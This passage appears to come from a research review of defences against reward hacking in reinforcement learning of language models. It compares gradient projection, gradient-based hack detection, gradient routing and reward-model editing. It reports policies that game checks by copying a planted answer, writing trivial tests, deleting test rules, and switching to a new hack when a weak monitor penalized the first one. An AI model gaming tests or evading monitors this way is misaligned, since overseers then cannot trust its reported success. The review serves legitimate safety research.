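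A developer also has to know that the data is clean. That was easy in this experiment because the loophole was a number the researchers had added themselves. If a reward model scores confident wording too highly and the worked solutions are also confidently worded, the trusted directions learned in the supervised run will include the exploit.

The planted loophole may also be unusually favourable to the method, because one strategy, copying the number, works on every problem. To study how much a shared strategy matters, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when every problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems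 accepted the same wrong answer, the share after training averaged 16%, with individual runs ranging from 2% to 56%.

This happens because all the problems share the same weights. Training on a problem where a particular wrong answer is accepted makes that answer more likely on every problem, and training on one where it is rejected makes it less likely. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own parameters. The learning rate also mattered. When it was tripled, the share of wrong answers with shared weights rose by 60 points.

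Deng and colleagues' loophole resembles the shared case because every problem rewards copying and so can push the weights in a similar direction. This may be why hacking appeared as a large drift. A reward model with many narrow flaws might cause no such drift, and ordinary training might suppress some of those flaws without any projection.

The study is a workshop paper that its authors call preliminary. It covers one model, one loophole and one kind of task, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication.

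### Do honest and harmful updates use different directions?

Wang, Pham and colleagues provide the best independent evidence that gradients can separate hacking from honest work. They used small LoRA adapters in five layers to compute, for each answer, the gradient that would make the model more likely to give it, then compressed that gradient into a short vector. They sorted the vectors into two clusters and had a strong language model inspect 16 answers from each to decide which cluster contained the hacks.

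On the planted mathematics loophole, this method detected hacks from the earliest checkpoints, before hacking became dominant around step 20. Monitors that read the model's reasoning did much worse at that stage. The researchers then took a partly trained model and fine-tuned it on its correct answers that looked honest. True accuracy rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% when they chose correct answers at random. Hacked and honest answers therefore tend to change the weights in distinguishable directions, but a few output directions from a separate clean run may not be enough to separate them.

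The strongest evidence against such a division comes from safety training. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) took the update that turns a base model into an aligned one and found its leading directions in each weight matrix. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, and projected the finished update onto those directions. If the directions were specific to good behaviour, the projection should have removed the effect of the harmful answers while keeping that of the mathematics.

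The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model when the projection kept a quarter of the available directions. GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Update | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 74% | 1.30 |
| Full update | 81% | 1.96 |
| Leading alignment directions only | 75% | 1.56 |
| Random directions only | 75% | 1.40 |

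Projecting updates onto the alignment directions preserved more of the harm than projecting them onto random directions, but no more of the mathematical ability. Across five models, Ponkshe and colleagues found that the leading directions strengthened both useful and harmful learning. They conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect on behaviour. Directions from training only for safety, including with DPO alone, gave the same result, and no single layer separated useful from harmful learning.

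This result does not refute trusted-direction projection. Ponkshe and colleagues projected an update after training, whereas TDGA projects every gradient and so also changes which answers the policy samples next. TDGA also takes its directions from the task itself rather than from general alignment. But Ponkshe and colleagues compared their chosen directions with random ones, which Deng and colleagues did not do, and the chosen directions did worse.

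### Removing a few directions instead of keeping a few

A gentler approach uses the reference data to decide what to remove. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, wanted safety training to leave general abilities intact. They computed one gradient on data about helpfulness and another on data about truthfulness, then subtracted from each safety gradient g the part that lay along them:

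g′ = g − UUᵀg.

Here g is the gradient of the whole model, flattened into one vector, and U has two columns, so the method removes at most two directions out of billions. TDGA, by contrast, keeps only 1 to 10 output directions in each matrix. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* uses the null-space constraints described earlier for the same purpose.

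In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, DPO on safety data lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 67.3% to 41.2%. With the projection, the score fell only to 63.8%. But the score on StrongReject, a test of refusing harmful requests, was 85.9% with the projection and 97.7% without it, so the projection preserved some of the model's ability by sacrificing safety. In a Qwen model, both scores were higher with the projection than without it. These experiments measure safety and loss of ability, not reward hacking.

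They are still informative about TDGA because they test what happens when the reference directions go out of date. Sun, Zhang and colleagues normally recomputed these directions every five steps. The table gives results for the Qwen model. SimpleQA tests factual knowledge.

| DPO on safety data | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 63.6% | 1.6% | 63.2% |
| Directions recomputed every 5 steps | 72.6% | 3.4% | 63.4% |
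| Every 10 steps | 65.0% | 2.9% | 61.9% |
| Never | 65.1% | 1.5% | 60.8% |

With fixed directions, almost all the benefit on these three tests disappeared. TDGA fixes its directions before reinforcement learning begins, so they may become a poor guide as the model changes. Deng and colleagues mention positive early results from updating the directions repeatedly but give no figures. Each update to the directions would need more training on clean data, and the new directions might be misleading if the policy had already begun to hack.

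### Learning the directions from hacks

Other methods start from examples of hacking. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* confines updates from flagged answers to a removable adapter and tests this method with a deliberately weak monitor. The policy could cheat by writing a trivial test, deleting a rule from the test or substituting an easier problem, but the monitor recognized only trivial tests. Penalizing flagged answers eliminated trivial tests, but the policy learned to delete the rule instead in about 26% of attempts.

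With routing, the other two hacks did not spread. The policy already earned full reward from trivial tests during training, so it had little to gain from another hack, and removing the adapter afterwards removed the trivial tests too. A control that trained the same two adapters without routing still hacked in about 22% of attempts after the removal, so the separation came from directing the updates, not from the extra parameters. Routing can fail if the policy produces only hacks, because it then has no honest answers to learn from. Removing the adapter may also discard something useful that it learned.

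Wu and Tang change the reward signal and leave the weight updates unrestricted. They find a direction in the model's activations associated with shortcuts, then lower the advantage of any answer that scores above its group's average along that direction.

*HARVE* (2026) corrects the reward model, so the policy can train without any restriction on its weights. Many reward models compute their score as wᵀh, where h is the network's final representation of an answer and w is a fixed vector. The method collects pairs in which the reward model prefers a hacked answer to a good one, averages the difference between their representations, and removes that direction from w. If w is (1, 2) and the hacking direction is (0, 1), the edited vector is (1, 0). The edit has the same weakness as projecting the policy's updates, because if the direction also carries information about real quality, removing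 it makes the reward model less accurate.
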